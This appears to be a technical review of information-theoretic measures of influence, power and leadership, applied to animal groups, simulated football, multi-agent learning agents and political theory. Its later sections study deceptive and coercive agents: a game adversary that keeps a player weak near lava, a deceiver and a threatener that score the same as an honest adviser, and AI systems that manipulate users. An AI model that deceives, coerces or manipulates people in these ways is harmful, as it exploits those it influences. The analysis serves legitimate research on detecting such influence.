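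Pairing a live animal with a robot lets researchers know which one can influence the other. *Information Flow in Animal-Robot Interactions* describes experiments with zebrafish and a robotic replica. As Butail and colleagues explain, the replica's movements in this kind of experiment are programmed in advance, so the fish can't affect them and any influence they appear to have on it must be an error. They add that the fish probably didn't see the replica as a leader. The experiments can therefore test whether transfer entropy identifies the correct direction of influence, but they are less informative about leadership between fish.

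### Errors with only two particles

Even with unlimited data and no outside causes, the method can find influence from a follower to a leader that ignores it. *Modes of information flow in collective cohesion* (2020) shows this with simulated particles that move at constant speed. At each step, the follower takes its heading partly or wholly from the leader if the leader is nearby, with some noise.

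When the leader picked a new heading at random at every step, transfer entropy and lagged mutual information from follower to leader were both zero, as they should be. When the leader's next heading depended on its current one, as an animal's does, both were positive. Transfer entropy was smaller, so conditioning on the leader's current heading removed only part of the error.

The study attributes the rest to the leader's earlier history, which affects both particles. Sorting the headings into six bins probably also contributed, because the follower's heading reflects the leader's heading one step earlier and so helps locate the leader's current heading within its bin.

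A variant of the model, also with the actions go and stop, shows the problem more clearly. A tosses a coin to choose its action in every odd round and repeats that action in the following even round. B always copies A's action from the previous round. An analyst who doesn't know which rounds are odd can use B's action to help predict A's next one. If B's action differs from A's, A has just changed, so it must have just tossed the coin and will repeat its action next. If they match, A may be about to toss again. With one step of history, the transfer entropy from B to A is 0.123 bits, although B has no influence on A.

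Transfer entropy from A to B is 0.811 bits, so the net score still correctly identifies A as the leader. Including A's last two actions in its history removes the error, but with real animals nobody knows how many past steps are enough.

*Modes of information flow in collective cohesion* instead recommends separating transfer entropy into the intrinsic and synergistic flows that James and colleagues defined. In this example, all 0.123 bits would count as synergistic. But in the particle model, a small intrinsic flow from follower to leader remained when the leader had a longer memory, so the separation doesn't fully solve the problem. De Lellis and colleagues later criticized this use of the intrinsic measure in *Inferring directional interactions in collective dynamics* (2023).

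Studies of human communication are open to the same errors. *Modes of information flow in collective cohesion* cites, as an example of the pairwise approach, a 2019 study by Takamizawa and Kawasaki that used transfer entropy to identify leaders and followers among people. If two people nod along to the same music, the one who reacts faster to the beat may look like the leader. Unlike with wild bats, though, a researcher can ask one person to lead and then check whether the method identifies that person.

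### Fish that turn and midges that swarm

When researchers compare the animals in a group two at a time, they can mistake indirect influence for direct influence. Lord, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Inference of Causal Information Flow in Collective Animal Behavior*, say that pairwise methods therefore tend to find too many links, however much data is available.

Three cameras recorded 126 laboratory swarms of midges, a kind of small fly, at 100 frames a second. For each midge, an algorithm searched for the other midge whose acceleration most improved a forecast of the first one's acceleration 0.05 seconds later, given the first one's own past. It then added more midges one at a time until none improved the forecast significantly, and finally removed any that the others had made redundant.

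A typical midge appeared to respond to two or three others at a time. The nearest neighbour often wasn't among them, and their number didn't seem to depend on the size of the swarm. Lord and colleagues suggest that a midge pays attention to a roughly constant number of others. The limit may also come from the data, because each analysis used only one second of flight (100 data points), and every midge added to the forecast makes the next one harder to detect.

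Any leadership in the swarms was brief. In one swarm of five midges, all the others appeared to respond to midge 4. In a window that started a third of a second later and shared two-thirds of its data with the first, midge 1 had the most followers. Lord and colleagues use "causal" in Granger's sense, so a common cause outside the swarm, such as air movement, could still explain some of the links.

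*Informative and misinformative interactions in a school of fish* looks at single moments instead of averages. Its researchers put five rummy-nose tetras in a ring-shaped tank, where the fish could only swim one way round or the other, and recorded 455 occasions on which the whole group turned back. At each moment, the local transfer entropy is

t(A → B) = log₂ [p(b′ | b⁽ᵏ⁾, a⁽ˡ⁾) / p(b′ | b⁽ᵏ⁾)]

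Local transfer entropy from A to B is positive when A's past made B's actual next movement look more likely, and negative when it made that movement look less likely. Its average over all moments is the ordinary transfer entropy. In the fish study, A's past was the angle between the two fish, and B's next movement was its change of heading. The study used a delay of 0.12 seconds because that gave the highest average.

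While a fish was turning, local transfer entropy to it was positive from fish that had already turned and negative from fish that hadn't. The first fish to turn was therefore informative about all the others, and the last was misleading about all of them. One would expect roughly this pattern from the order of the turns alone, because the direction a fish is swimming suggests that its neighbours will swim the same way.

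The pattern could have been similar if all five fish had turned in response to the same outside disturbance, some faster than others. The researchers made this less likely by putting curtains around the tank and isolating it from vibrations. They still present the result as what an observer can predict, and say that only an intervention could establish a causal effect.

The analysis also couldn't identify a fish that habitually leads, because the researchers pooled the data from all pairs and assumed that every fish follows the same rules. The order of turning varied from one occasion to the next. The researchers assumed the movements were Gaussian, so transfer entropy had no advantage over Granger causality in this study.

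### Simulated football

In *Quantifying Long-Range Interactions and Coherent Structure in Multi-Agent Dynamics* (2017), Cliff, Lizier and colleagues analysed 400 games of simulated football from RoboCup, a robotics competition. A team called Gliders played against Cyrus and HELIOS, with each player controlled by a separate program. For each player, Cliff and colleagues found the opponent whose movements gave the highest transfer entropy to that player, after conditioning on the ball's position.

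All the Cyrus players responded most to the same opponent, Gliders' right centre-back. This defender's movements probably reflected where play was going, since Cyrus preferred to attack on that side. It is hard to believe that one defender was directing the whole opposing team. Conditioning on the ball's position may not have completely removed the direction of play as a common cause, especially with only one step of history.

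Gliders used the finding to strengthen its defence on that side, and its average winning margin rose from 1.55 to 1.80 goals over more than 6,000 games. This confirms that Cyrus's play was lopsided, which was also visible in the path of the ball, but it doesn't confirm who influenced whom.

The players' programs could provide a much better test. Several of the researchers had helped develop Gliders, so for that team they could have checked whether a player's program used the position of the opponent that the analysis picked out. They could also have moved that opponent and rerun the same moment. But the study's purpose was to learn as much as possible from positions alone, as an analyst would have to do with an unknown team.

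Cliff and colleagues also compared how strongly each team responded to the other. Their measure of Gliders' relative responsiveness is the average transfer entropy to Gliders players from their opponents, minus the average in the other direction. This is net transfer entropy again, so a team with a high value would count as the follower. These are its correlations with Gliders' winning margin:

| Who responds to whom | Against Cyrus | Against HELIOS |
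|---|---|---|
| All players to all opponents | −0.60 | −0.47 |
| Defenders to opposing attackers | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Midfielders to opposing midfielders | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| Attackers to opposing defenders | −0.43 | 0.21 |

Overall, Gliders did better when it was less of a follower, but it also did better when its defenders followed the opposing attackers more closely. Cliff and colleagues think the second result reflects good marking, in which a defender stays close to an attacker to keep it from scoring. They suggest that responsiveness and the score probably share an underlying cause, and don't claim that responsiveness causes wins or losses.

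### Moving first and having power

A leader by net transfer entropy need not have power over its followers. When a defender marks an attacker, the defender responds to the attacker, so the attacker is the leader by this measure, even though the defender may be preventing it from doing what it wants. Cliff and colleagues warn against interpreting responsiveness as being dominated or driven, since a player that responds strongly could be marking an opponent well or chasing it helplessly.

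An animal can also become a leader just by paying less attention to the others. *Identifying differences in the rules of interaction between individuals in moving animal groups* (2016) finds that in pairs of mosquitofish, the fish usually in front is less likely to turn towards its partner than the fish usually behind is. Mwaffo, Butail and Porfiri (2017), in *Analysis of Pairwise Interactions in a Maximum Likelihood Sense to Identify Leaders in a Group*, define a leader as an individual that strongly influences the others and barely responds to them.

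Whether a leading fish has power over its partner depends on what the partner would do if the leader went somewhere else. If the partner would follow it away from food, the leader has considerable power, even if it never uses that power. If both fish are heading for the same food and one sets off sooner, the leader has none. Recordings of the two cases could look identical, so to tell them apart a researcher would have to change the leader's course, for instance by replacing the leader with a robot that the other fish accepts.

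Leadership in movement needn't match rank. *Informative and misinformative interactions in a school of fish* cites a study that used delay correlation to identify which pigeons led in flocks of up to ten birds. Later work found that this leadership network didn't match the hierarchy among the birds.

Transfer entropy can also miss leaders. Cliff and colleagues describe a simulated swarm of robots in which some members had extra information to act on. The other robots treated these "covert leaders" like any other member of the swarm. The leaders didn't send more transfer entropy than the followers did, but they received less, so the researchers could identify them by how little they responded.

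Information-theoretic measures would also miss the influence of a bird that flies perfectly straight, even if the whole flock would turn whenever it did, because its heading never varies.

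## Influence an agent could have and influence it exercises

Political theorists trying to define power also had to allow for influence that never appears in a record of behaviour, because a ruler whom everyone obeys may rarely need to act.

### Power over another

The best-known definition of power, from the political scientist Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957), is that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B wouldn't otherwise do. Dahl imagines standing on a street corner and commanding drivers to keep to the right. They comply, but he has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman does have power over drivers if he makes them turn at a junction where most normally go straight.

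Dahl measures the amount of power as a difference between two probabilities:

M = P(B does x | A does w) − P(B does x | A does not do w)

Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has a 1% chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. Asking him politely makes no difference. If Dahl threatens to fail him unless he reads it, the chance rises to 99%, so M is 0.98. Dahl adds that this amount is meaningful only when stated with what A does (the threat) and which of B's responses it affects (Jones's holiday reading).

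In the go-or-stop example, where B obeys nine times in ten, M is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, however often A sends each signal. M can also be negative, as in Dahl's example of a son who goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay home and mow the lawn. Riker (1964) points out in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power* that someone who expects such defiance can get what he wants by ordering the opposite, so negative power is still an ability to influence.

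Dahl deliberately avoided the question of whether power is a kind of causation, so M can be high when A has no effect on B. When a lamp drives both agents, for example, M is 0.8 even though B never looks at A. Dahl required that A act before B and that there be some connection between them, but a hidden cause that reaches A first can satisfy both conditions. The formula must therefore use the probabilities that result from setting A's action from outside.

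Dahl's wording is about what A *can* do. Peter Morriss developed this idea in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987), arguing that power is an ability and that equating it with its exercise is a mistake. For example, a parked car is still able to reach 150 kilometres an hour. Steven Lukes argued in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that A can also have power over B by shaping what B wants, in which case there may be no order, threat or conflict to observe.

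A measure of A's power over B should compare what B does under different actions by A, with everything else held fixed, and it shouldn't fall just because A seldom acts. If Lukes is right, it should also cover A's influence on how B came to respond the way it does. Measures based on intervention can make the comparison, but they will still fall when A seldom acts if they weight A's actions by how often A actually takes them.

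### The predictable commander

Realised influence, meaning influence measured under the policies the agents actually follow, can't exceed the source's own entropy. For mutual information the proof takes one line, because the uncertainty that remains about A can't be negative:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B) ≤ H(A)

The same limit applies to causal strength, and to information flow when the experimenter imposes nothing else. In both, as in the social influence reward, the divergence for an action a is at most log₂ [1 / p(a)], and averaging this limit over A's actions gives H(A).

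If a commander orders "go" 99% of the time, his orders have an entropy of only 0.081 bits, which is the most influence he could exercise with them even if his soldiers obeyed perfectly. If they obey nine times in ten, his realised influence is 0.025 bits, while his potential influence, the most he could have by changing how often he gives each order, is 0.531 bits.

The figure of 0.025 bits is therefore ambiguous. A commander who gave the two orders equally often would also get 0.025 bits if his soldiers obeyed about 59% of the time, which is hardly better than chance.

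### The threat that works

Suppose a teacher tells every class that anyone who doesn't read the book will fail. Everyone reads it, so nobody fails. The announcement, the reading and the grades never vary, so every measure of realised influence is zero. If the teacher instead threatened a random half of the students, and the students responded as Jones did, the mutual information between threat and reading would be 0.919 bits.

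A less effective threat can produce an even more misleading record. If one student in ten ignores the threat and the teacher fails each of them, whether a student does the reading determines the grade. Directed information is then 0.469 bits per student from the students to the teacher and zero in the other direction, which makes it look as if the students control the teacher.

Intervening on the grades wouldn't correct this. If an experimenter took over the grading and failed half the students at random, the grades would give them no reason to read the book. The teacher influences students through a policy of failing anyone who hasn't read it, and random grading removes that policy. To measure the threat's influence, the experimenter has to vary the policy and make sure the students know which one applies.

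### Capacity as potential influence

The usual measure of potential influence is channel capacity, which here is the largest information flow that any choice of frequencies for A's actions can produce:

C(A → B) = max over p(a) of Σ p(a) p(b | do(a)) log₂ [p(b | do(a)) / Σ p(a′) p(b | do(a′))]

Riker compares five formal definitions of power. The closest to a measure of the influence an agent could have is the psychologist Dorwin Cartwright's, which defines A's power over B as the strength of the strongest act available to A. Riker finds at least four different meanings in the five definitions and doubts that any more general formula could combine them.

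Capacity also differs from Dahl's M. If A can raise the chance of a response from 10% to 90%, M is 0.8 and capacity is 0.531 bits. Raising it from 20% to 100% gives the same M but a capacity of 0.618 bits. In another of Dahl's examples, a televised appeal by the President raises the chance that the Senate will vote for a tax increase from 10% to 40%. The capacity is only 0.092 bits, though most people would call that considerable power.

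Janzing and colleagues prefer mutual information to capacity. This choice suits their purpose, which is to distinguish strong arrows in a causal diagram from those weak enough to leave out. It suits the study of power much less well, because an order that A almost never gives may matter most.

Dahl could get each of ten students to come to an exam on a Friday afternoon, and the police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought there was no valid way to say who had more power, but measuring influence in bits might seem to provide one. If Dahl could summon each student separately, and none would otherwise come, his capacity would be 10 bits. If the police could deal with each driver separately, and every driver would otherwise overstay, each driver would add 0.322 bits to the police's capacity, which would exceed Dahl's once there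 were 32 drivers.

However, if Dahl can only decide whether to hold the exam for the whole class, he has one yes-or-no choice, so his capacity is at most 1 bit however many students are in the class. A ruler who can choose only between war and peace also has a capacity of at most 1 bit. Capacity depends on how many different outcomes A can bring about, not on how many people those outcomes affect or how badly.

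### Empowerment

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005 as a measure of an agent's control over what it can perceive. It is the capacity of the channel from the agent's next n actions to what it observes after them:

Empowerment = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ)

Here Oₙ is the observation that follows the last action, and empowerment is calculated from the agent's current situation. As *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains, empowerment is zero if the agent's actions have no effect, and log₂ N bits if it can choose freely among N distinguishable states.

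Suppose a piece on a grid can stay put or move one square up, down, left or right. From an open area, it can reach 25 squares in three moves, so its empowerment is log₂ 25 ≈ 4.64 bits. From a corner it can reach only 10, which gives 3.32 bits. The piece doesn't have to move for its empowerment to be high.

In Klyubin's version, the agent chooses all n actions in advance. Philippe Capdepuy's 2011 thesis lets the agent react to what it observes along the way, and replaces mutual information with directed information from its actions to all its observations. Suppose A and B both see a coin toss before each round, and B follows A's signal on heads and does the opposite on tails. If A has to choose ten signals before the first toss, they carry no information about B's tenth action. If A can see each toss before signalling, it can control B's action in every round, and Capdepuy's measure is 1 bit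 per round.

Transfer empowerment measures one agent's potential influence over another. Salge and Polani (2017) define it as the channel capacity from agent A's actions to what agent B later senses. Ordinary empowerment uses A's own later observations instead, so it covers everything A can affect and then observe, and doesn't isolate A's influence over B.

### An adversary that keeps its victim alive

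Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, used transfer empowerment to control an adversary in a simple dungeon game. On each turn, the adversary chose the action with the highest expected value of

0.5 × its own empowerment − 0.5 × the player's empowerment + 0.1 × its transfer empowerment to the player

All three terms looked three steps ahead. The last was meant to keep the adversary where it could affect what the player sensed, so that it might be able to reduce the player's empowerment later.

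This term alone would have drawn the adversary towards the player. But when the researchers used these weights and let the adversary shoot, it stayed in its own half of the arena, where it could move more freely, and fired only when the player entered it. The adversary chased the player when the researchers gave more weight to the player's empowerment and less to its own. In a level with remote-controlled turrets, transfer empowerment was highest on and around the triggers for the turrets that could hit the player, so the adversary could strongly influence the player from far away.

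In an arena surrounded by lava, the adversary pushed the player into the lava and blocked the way back. When the researchers also let the adversary heal the player, it did so just before the player died, but left the player too weak to reach safety. Keeping the player alive raised the adversary's own empowerment because it could still control a living player. When the researchers reduced the weight on the adversary's empowerment, it let the player die.

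These observations come from a few scenarios, so they show what such an agent may do but not how often it does so. The adversary also assumed that the player chose every action at random. Guckelsberger and colleagues recognise this as a weakness, since a real player would avoid the lava.

### Rewarding potential influence on a partner's actions

A can have high transfer empowerment to B's sensors without having any effect on B's decisions. If A can switch a light in B's room on or off and B takes no notice, the capacity to B's sensors is 1 bit and the capacity to B's actions is zero. van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022), in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*, therefore measure the capacity from A's action to B's next action in a given state s:

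E(A → B | s) = max over ω of I(Aₜ; Bₜ₊₁ | s)

Here ω is a hypothetical policy for A, used only to calculate the capacity, so A's real policy can be completely predictable. The researchers see this as an advantage over the social influence reward of Jaques and colleagues, which requires both agents to vary their actions even when one action is clearly best.

Their aim was to stop agents from learning to expect particular behaviour from a partner instead of reacting to what the partner does. They tested pairs in which a speaker knew which landmark was the target and a listener had to reach it. In the simple task, the speaker had a symbol for each landmark. In the second, it had fewer symbols than landmarks, so giving directions probably worked better than naming the target. The hard task added obstacles, and the listener couldn't see the landmarks. Lower scores are better:

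| Training reward | Simple task, distance from target | Second task, distance | Hard task, distance | Hard task, collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.221 | 0.440 | 0.520 | 0.603 |
| With social influence | 0.716 | 0.949 | 1.076 | 0.220 |
| With transfer empowerment | 0.414 | 0.460 | 0.440 | 0.266 |

Transfer empowerment brought the listener closest to the target only in the hard task, where it also cut collisions by more than half compared with the task reward alone. It hurt performance in the simple task. The learning curves average only three training runs, and the social influence agents used a different, decentralised training method, which may partly explain their poor results.

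The researchers also fixed the speaker's symbol and observed where the trained listener went. With transfer empowerment, the speaker could use the symbols to control the listener's movements almost perfectly, including one symbol that made it wait, because the reward also trained the listener to be more responsive. This helped because the two agents shared a goal, but van der Heiden and colleagues acknowledge that the measure doesn't depend on whether a reaction is good.

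### One agent's power as the other's plasticity

Responsiveness can also be measured from the target's side. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define an agent's plasticity as the influence of what it observes on what it does. To measure this over any stretch of time, they extend directed information to two separate windows. Write A[r, s] for A's actions from round r to round s, and likewise for B. The generalised directed information is

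I(A[r, s] → B[u, v]) = Σ I(A[r, min(s, i)]; Bᵢ | A[1, r − 1], B[1, i − 1]), summed over i = max(r, u), …, v

Conditioning on A's actions before round r means that the measure counts only the information added by A's actions in the window. In the delayed game, where B follows A's signal from the previous round nine times in ten, A's signals in rounds 5 to 9 give 2.66 bits about B's actions in rounds 6 to 10. A's signals in rounds 1 to 5 give only 0.531 bits about those same actions, because only the round 5 signal affects any of them.

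If A and B observe only each other's actions, the information from A's actions to B's is both A's empowerment and B's plasticity. The proof swaps the labels, so the result follows from the definitions rather than being a discovery about agents. Abel and colleagues illustrate it with poker, where a player with more chips can make more bets, which makes her more empowered and her opponent potentially more plastic. But a player who folds every hand has no realised influence, however many chips she has. The example therefore describes potential influence, while the proof concerns two agents as they actually behave.

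The paper also proves a limit on the sum of an agent's empowerment and plasticity over the same two windows. For two agents with two actions each, the total over ten rounds can't exceed 10 bits. In general, each agent's record gives a value, the number of steps times the logarithm of the number of options, and the limit is the smaller of the two values. (The paper writes the number of steps as the last round minus the first, but one must be added, or the limit for a single round would be zero.) The limit follows from the conservation law, because the two flows add up to a mutual information that can't exceed the entropy of either record.

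Abel and colleagues describe a tension between empowerment and plasticity because no agent can have the maximum of both at once, but both can rise together below that limit. Two agents that ignore each other have zero empowerment and plasticity, while two that follow each other's last action nine times in ten have 2.22 bits of each over ten rounds.

Abel and colleagues also show that an agent has zero plasticity in any deterministic environment. As in the copying game, signals determined entirely by B's earlier actions add nothing to a forecast that already uses those actions. In the simplest case, a commander always says "go", and B's plasticity is zero however obedient B is. Abel and colleagues argue that an agent has nothing to respond to in an environment that couldn't have turned out differently. They also allow plasticity to be defined as the maximum over a set of environments, which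 makes it positive if the set includes a commander who varies his orders.

In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) worked out how an agent could maximise its plasticity. A Bellman equation sets the value of a situation equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. In a two-state environment where only one state gave the agent control over what came next, their method reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment.

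That value was zero because the calculation used only the agent's own policy, which always took the same action in each state and so made its actions predictable. The agent could still have chosen a different action in the state that gave it control, so the zero doesn't mean it had lost that control.

In a larger test, the agent could enter a room where it could move freely or one where every move took it to a random place. It headed for the random room. Reacting to events raises plasticity even when the events mean nothing, and *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) warns that a high value may reflect simple reaction rather than learning. Lucas and Precup describe their work as preliminary and note that policies their equation ranks as equal can differ in directed information.

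### Actions the source would never take

Capacity counts every action A could take, even one A would never choose. Riker mentions that the economist John Harsanyi amended Dahl's definition to include opportunity costs, meaning what A gives up by acting. One could amend capacity in the same way by limiting how often A can take each action. If opportunity costs limit the commander to ordering "stop" at most 10% of the time, his potential influence is 0.211 bits instead of 0.531. With a limit of 1%, it is 0.025 bits.

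But when A makes threats, we should also count the actions A never takes. Suppose two teachers threaten to fail any student who doesn't read a book, and neither ever fails anyone. The first never has to because the students do the reading, while the second wouldn't dare. The difference between them is what they would do if a student refused. Even the second teacher has influence as long as the students believe his threat.

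Capacity can also include abilities that A doesn't know how to use. Suppose B can pass through a gate only if A enters the right four-digit code. The capacity from A's choice of code to B's passage is 1 bit even if A has no idea what the code is. If A guesses at random, the realised influence is about 0.0015 bits per attempt. Abel and colleagues' definition can exclude such abilities because it takes the maximum over a chosen set of policies, and the analyst can leave out those that require knowledge A lacks, though the result then depends on what the analyst thinks A knows.

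### Targets that change how they respond

Capacity also assumes that B's response to each action doesn't depend on how often A uses it. Soldiers may obey "stop" because their commander says it only when there is good reason. Suppose they obey his orders nine times in ten as long as "stop" makes up no more than 10% of them, and ignore him completely if he uses it more often. The most he could achieve is then 0.211 bits, below the calculated capacity of 0.531 bits.

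An alternative is to let A choose a long-term policy, give B time to adapt, and then measure how much B's behaviour depends on A's choice. This would also cover the teacher's threat. It requires either many long trials or a reliable model of how B learns, and the result may depend on how long B has to adapt.

The power that Lukes describes is even harder to measure. Suppose A spends years convincing B that going is always right. B now goes no matter what A signals, so Dahl's M is zero, and so are the realised influence and the capacity of A's signals. Forcing A to signal "stop" would not reveal A's influence, because B would go anyway. To detect it, an experimenter would have to compare B with someone A had never tried to convince.

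## Helping, manipulating and coercing

Dahl's definition of power covers both a doctor who gets a patient to take medicine and a blackmailer who gets a victim to pay. Measures of influence in bits are just as broad, and can give the same score to a helpful source, a dishonest one and a threatening one.

### Three sources with the same score

Suppose B has to decide whether to cross the road that A can see and B can't. The road is clear in half the rounds, and a truck is coming in the other half. Crossing a clear road earns B 1 point, crossing in front of a truck loses it 5, and stopping earns nothing. On its own, B does best to stop every time, because crossing blindly loses 2 points on average. Each round has a new B that has never met A.

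A could be any of three agents. An adviser watches the road and signals "go" when it is clear. A deceiver also watches the road, but signals "go" when a truck is coming. A threatener ignores the road, tosses a coin to choose its signal, and fines B 10 points for disobeying. B trusts the first two and fears the third, and obeys each nine times in ten.

| Source | Mutual information | Capacity | Dahl's M | B's average points per round |
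|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Deceiver | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.8 | −2.2 |
| Threatener | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.8 | −2.0 |

The three cases get the same scores because the formulas have no term for B's points, B's beliefs, or the other actions B could have taken. Any other measure built only from the probabilities of A's signals and B's responses would also score the cases equally. Intervening on A's signal doesn't distinguish them either, because B goes 90% of the time after a forced "go" in all three.

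Conditioning on the road distinguishes only the threatener from the other sources. The conditional mutual information is 0.531 bits for the threatener, whose signals don't depend on the road, and zero for the adviser and the deceiver, whose signals the road determines. The full record shows that the adviser and the deceiver use "go" in opposite ways, but we can't tell which of them is helping unless we know that trucks are bad for B.

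### Must an influential message help the listener?

Jaques and colleagues accept that one agent may influence another in a non-cooperative way, but argue that this problem doesn't arise when the influence passes through messages, because nothing forces a listener to act on a message. In their second experiment, the agents learned how to move from the game's reward alone, so a listener should change its plans only if the message helps it earn more. They conclude that an influential message must contain something useful to the listener.

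To check this, they compared how much agents were influenced with how much reward those agents earned, using 100 combinations of settings and random seeds for both games. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest, with p below 0.001 in each.

This supports the argument somewhat, but a correlation between influence and reward has the same weakness as a correlation between two agents' actions. Settings that help agents learn well could make them both better listeners and better apple collectors, even if the messages contributed little to their rewards. A stronger test would be to retrain the agents with scrambled messages, as Lowe and colleagues did with theirs, and see whether the listeners earned less.

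Jaques and colleagues note that their agents met repeatedly, so a speaker that lied would have lost its influence as listeners learned to ignore it. They don't expect this protection to hold in one-shot interactions. The deceiver at the roadside gets away with its lies because each B meets it only once.

Threats are a problem even when the agents meet repeatedly. The argument compares acting on a message with ignoring it, and by that comparison the threatener counts as helpful. B loses an average of 5 points per round if it ignores the signals and always stops, because it is fined in half of all rounds, but only 1 if it always obeys. Training B on its own reward therefore teaches it to obey, even though it would have lost nothing without the threatener.

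Agents in Cleanup and Harvest could threaten each other, since their beam takes 50 points from whoever it hits. Jaques and colleagues report no threats. An agent would have had to learn from the game's reward alone to carry out its threats.

### The prosecutor and the judge

A listener may also gain nothing from a message even when the sender makes no lies or threats. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge gets 1 point for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one, while the prosecutor gets 1 point for every conviction. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but the law requires him to report the full outcome honestly, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

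With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. The prosecutor's best investigation reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people get a "guilty" report, and the other 40 get an "innocent" one. A defendant with a "guilty" report is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge loses nothing by convicting, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour. The conviction rate rises from 0 to 60%. The prosecutor can't raise it further, because she will convict only if at least half of the people with that report are guilty, and only 30 of the 100 defendants are.

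The report completely determines the verdict, so the mutual information between them is the entropy of the verdict:

−0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.97 bits

This is almost the maximum for a choice between two verdicts. But the judge now convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, so she is right 70% of the time, as before. The report gives her only 0.28 bits about whether the defendant is guilty.

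| Investigation | Conviction rate | Influence on the verdict, in bits | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 70% |
| Reveals everything | 30% | 0.88 | 100% |
| Best for the prosecutor | 60% | 0.97 | 70% |
| Most influential | 50% | 1 | 70% to 80% |

The result hardly depends on the tie. If the prosecutor's investigation reported "guilty" for 42% of innocent defendants instead of 43%, the judge would strictly prefer to convict, and her accuracy would rise only to 70.6%.

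A prosecutor rewarded for influence would choose the last row of the table. He would aim for a 50% conviction rate, and the reward would give him no reason to prefer 80% accuracy to 70%. It would even discourage him from choosing an investigation that reveals everything, which is best for the judge but has less influence on the verdict.

Both of Jaques and colleagues' premises hold here. The judge is free to ignore the report, and she acts only on her own reward. These premises imply that a listener who knows how the messages arise can't lose by listening, on average, but may gain nothing. Other people can still lose. Without the investigation the judge convicts no innocent defendants, and with it she convicts 30 innocent people for every 100 defendants tried.

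The example isn't unusual. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can gain from persuasion whenever the receiver wouldn't already do what the sender wants and a slight change in the receiver's beliefs wouldn't change her action.

But the prosecutor needs evidence. If he could only assert that a defendant was guilty, he would do so every time, the judge would ignore him, and his influence would be zero. Economists call such costless, unverifiable messages cheap talk. Jaques and colleagues cite Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 paper, *Strategic Information Transmission*, for the result that speakers convey less information as their interests diverge from their listeners'.

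The symbols in Jaques and colleagues' games are cheap talk too, so influence through them is some evidence of common interest, at least once listeners have learned how speakers behave. The same inference would fail in court, where the sender commits to an investigation in advance. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that under such commitment, bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can reduce communication.

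### Adding the target's payoff

The obvious way to separate the adviser from the other two sources is to include B's points:

benefit to B = B's expected payoff with A's influence − B's expected payoff without it

Jaques and colleagues similarly suggest in their conclusion that an agent could develop a form of "empathy" by simulating how its actions affect another agent's value function, which is the total reward that agent can expect. The calculation would swap A's action as before, but would compare B's expected reward instead of its action probabilities.

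Most methods that account for the value of influence measure that value by the team's payoff, as Wang and colleagues' value of interaction does in part. According to Yu and colleagues, an earlier method called PMIC raises mutual information in episodes with high returns and lowers it in episodes with low ones. They object that evaluating a whole episode doesn't show an agent which of its actions to repeat. *CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, evaluates individual actions. It multiplies one vehicle's influence on another's next action by how much that action adds to the team's utility, so that vehicles learn to encourage helpful actions and discourage harmful ones.

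This works well enough when the agents share a reward. But if one car forces another to wait so that ten can pass, a measure based on the team's utility would count that as help, even though the waiting driver doesn't benefit.

The benefit to B also depends on what "without A's influence" means. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) measures a deceived agent's loss by comparing its decision with that of an agent that reasons deeply enough to see through the deception. At the roadside, such an agent would do the opposite of what the deceiver signalled. With the same 10% error rate, it would earn 0.2 points per round, so B's loss is 2.4 points per round. Compared with a B that never met the deceiver, the loss is 2.2 points.

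Choosing the baseline is much harder with people. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reject the simplest baseline, which is how the person was at the start, because people change anyway and many changes are good for them. Some researchers try to estimate how a user's preferences would have shifted without a recommender system, the software that decides which posts or videos to show. But "without" could mean random posts, posts in order of date, a competitor's system, or no platform.

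Payoffs are also hard to obtain unless a programmer has written them down. Carroll and colleagues propose asking users what they want, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking them later whether they approve of how they have changed. They warn that this doesn't avoid value judgements. The power that Lukes describes is a particular problem for the second question, since a person whose wants A has reshaped will probably approve of the change.

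### Can we infer help from policies alone?

In *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Selmonaj, Štrupl and colleagues (2025) try to do without payoffs. Their method, Intended Cooperation Values, uses only the agents' policies. They reason that a helpful action often makes it clearer what a teammate should do. In their introductory example, two players must reach a target. When the first steps on a key and opens a lock, the second becomes more likely to head for the opening.

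They measure how decided B is as

certainty = log₂ (number of B's actions) − H(B's action)

B's certainty is zero when all its actions are equally likely and highest when B is sure to take one of them. The agents choose their moves simultaneously, but the method carries them out one at a time in a random order. After A's move, it calculates what B's policy would be in the new state and credits A with the change in B's certainty. A's score is the average of this credit over orders and time steps. The method is based on the Shapley value, which divides a group's winnings among its members.

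A second score measures agreement by comparing what two agents would do in each other's positions. Agent A scores higher when its moves make their policies more alike.

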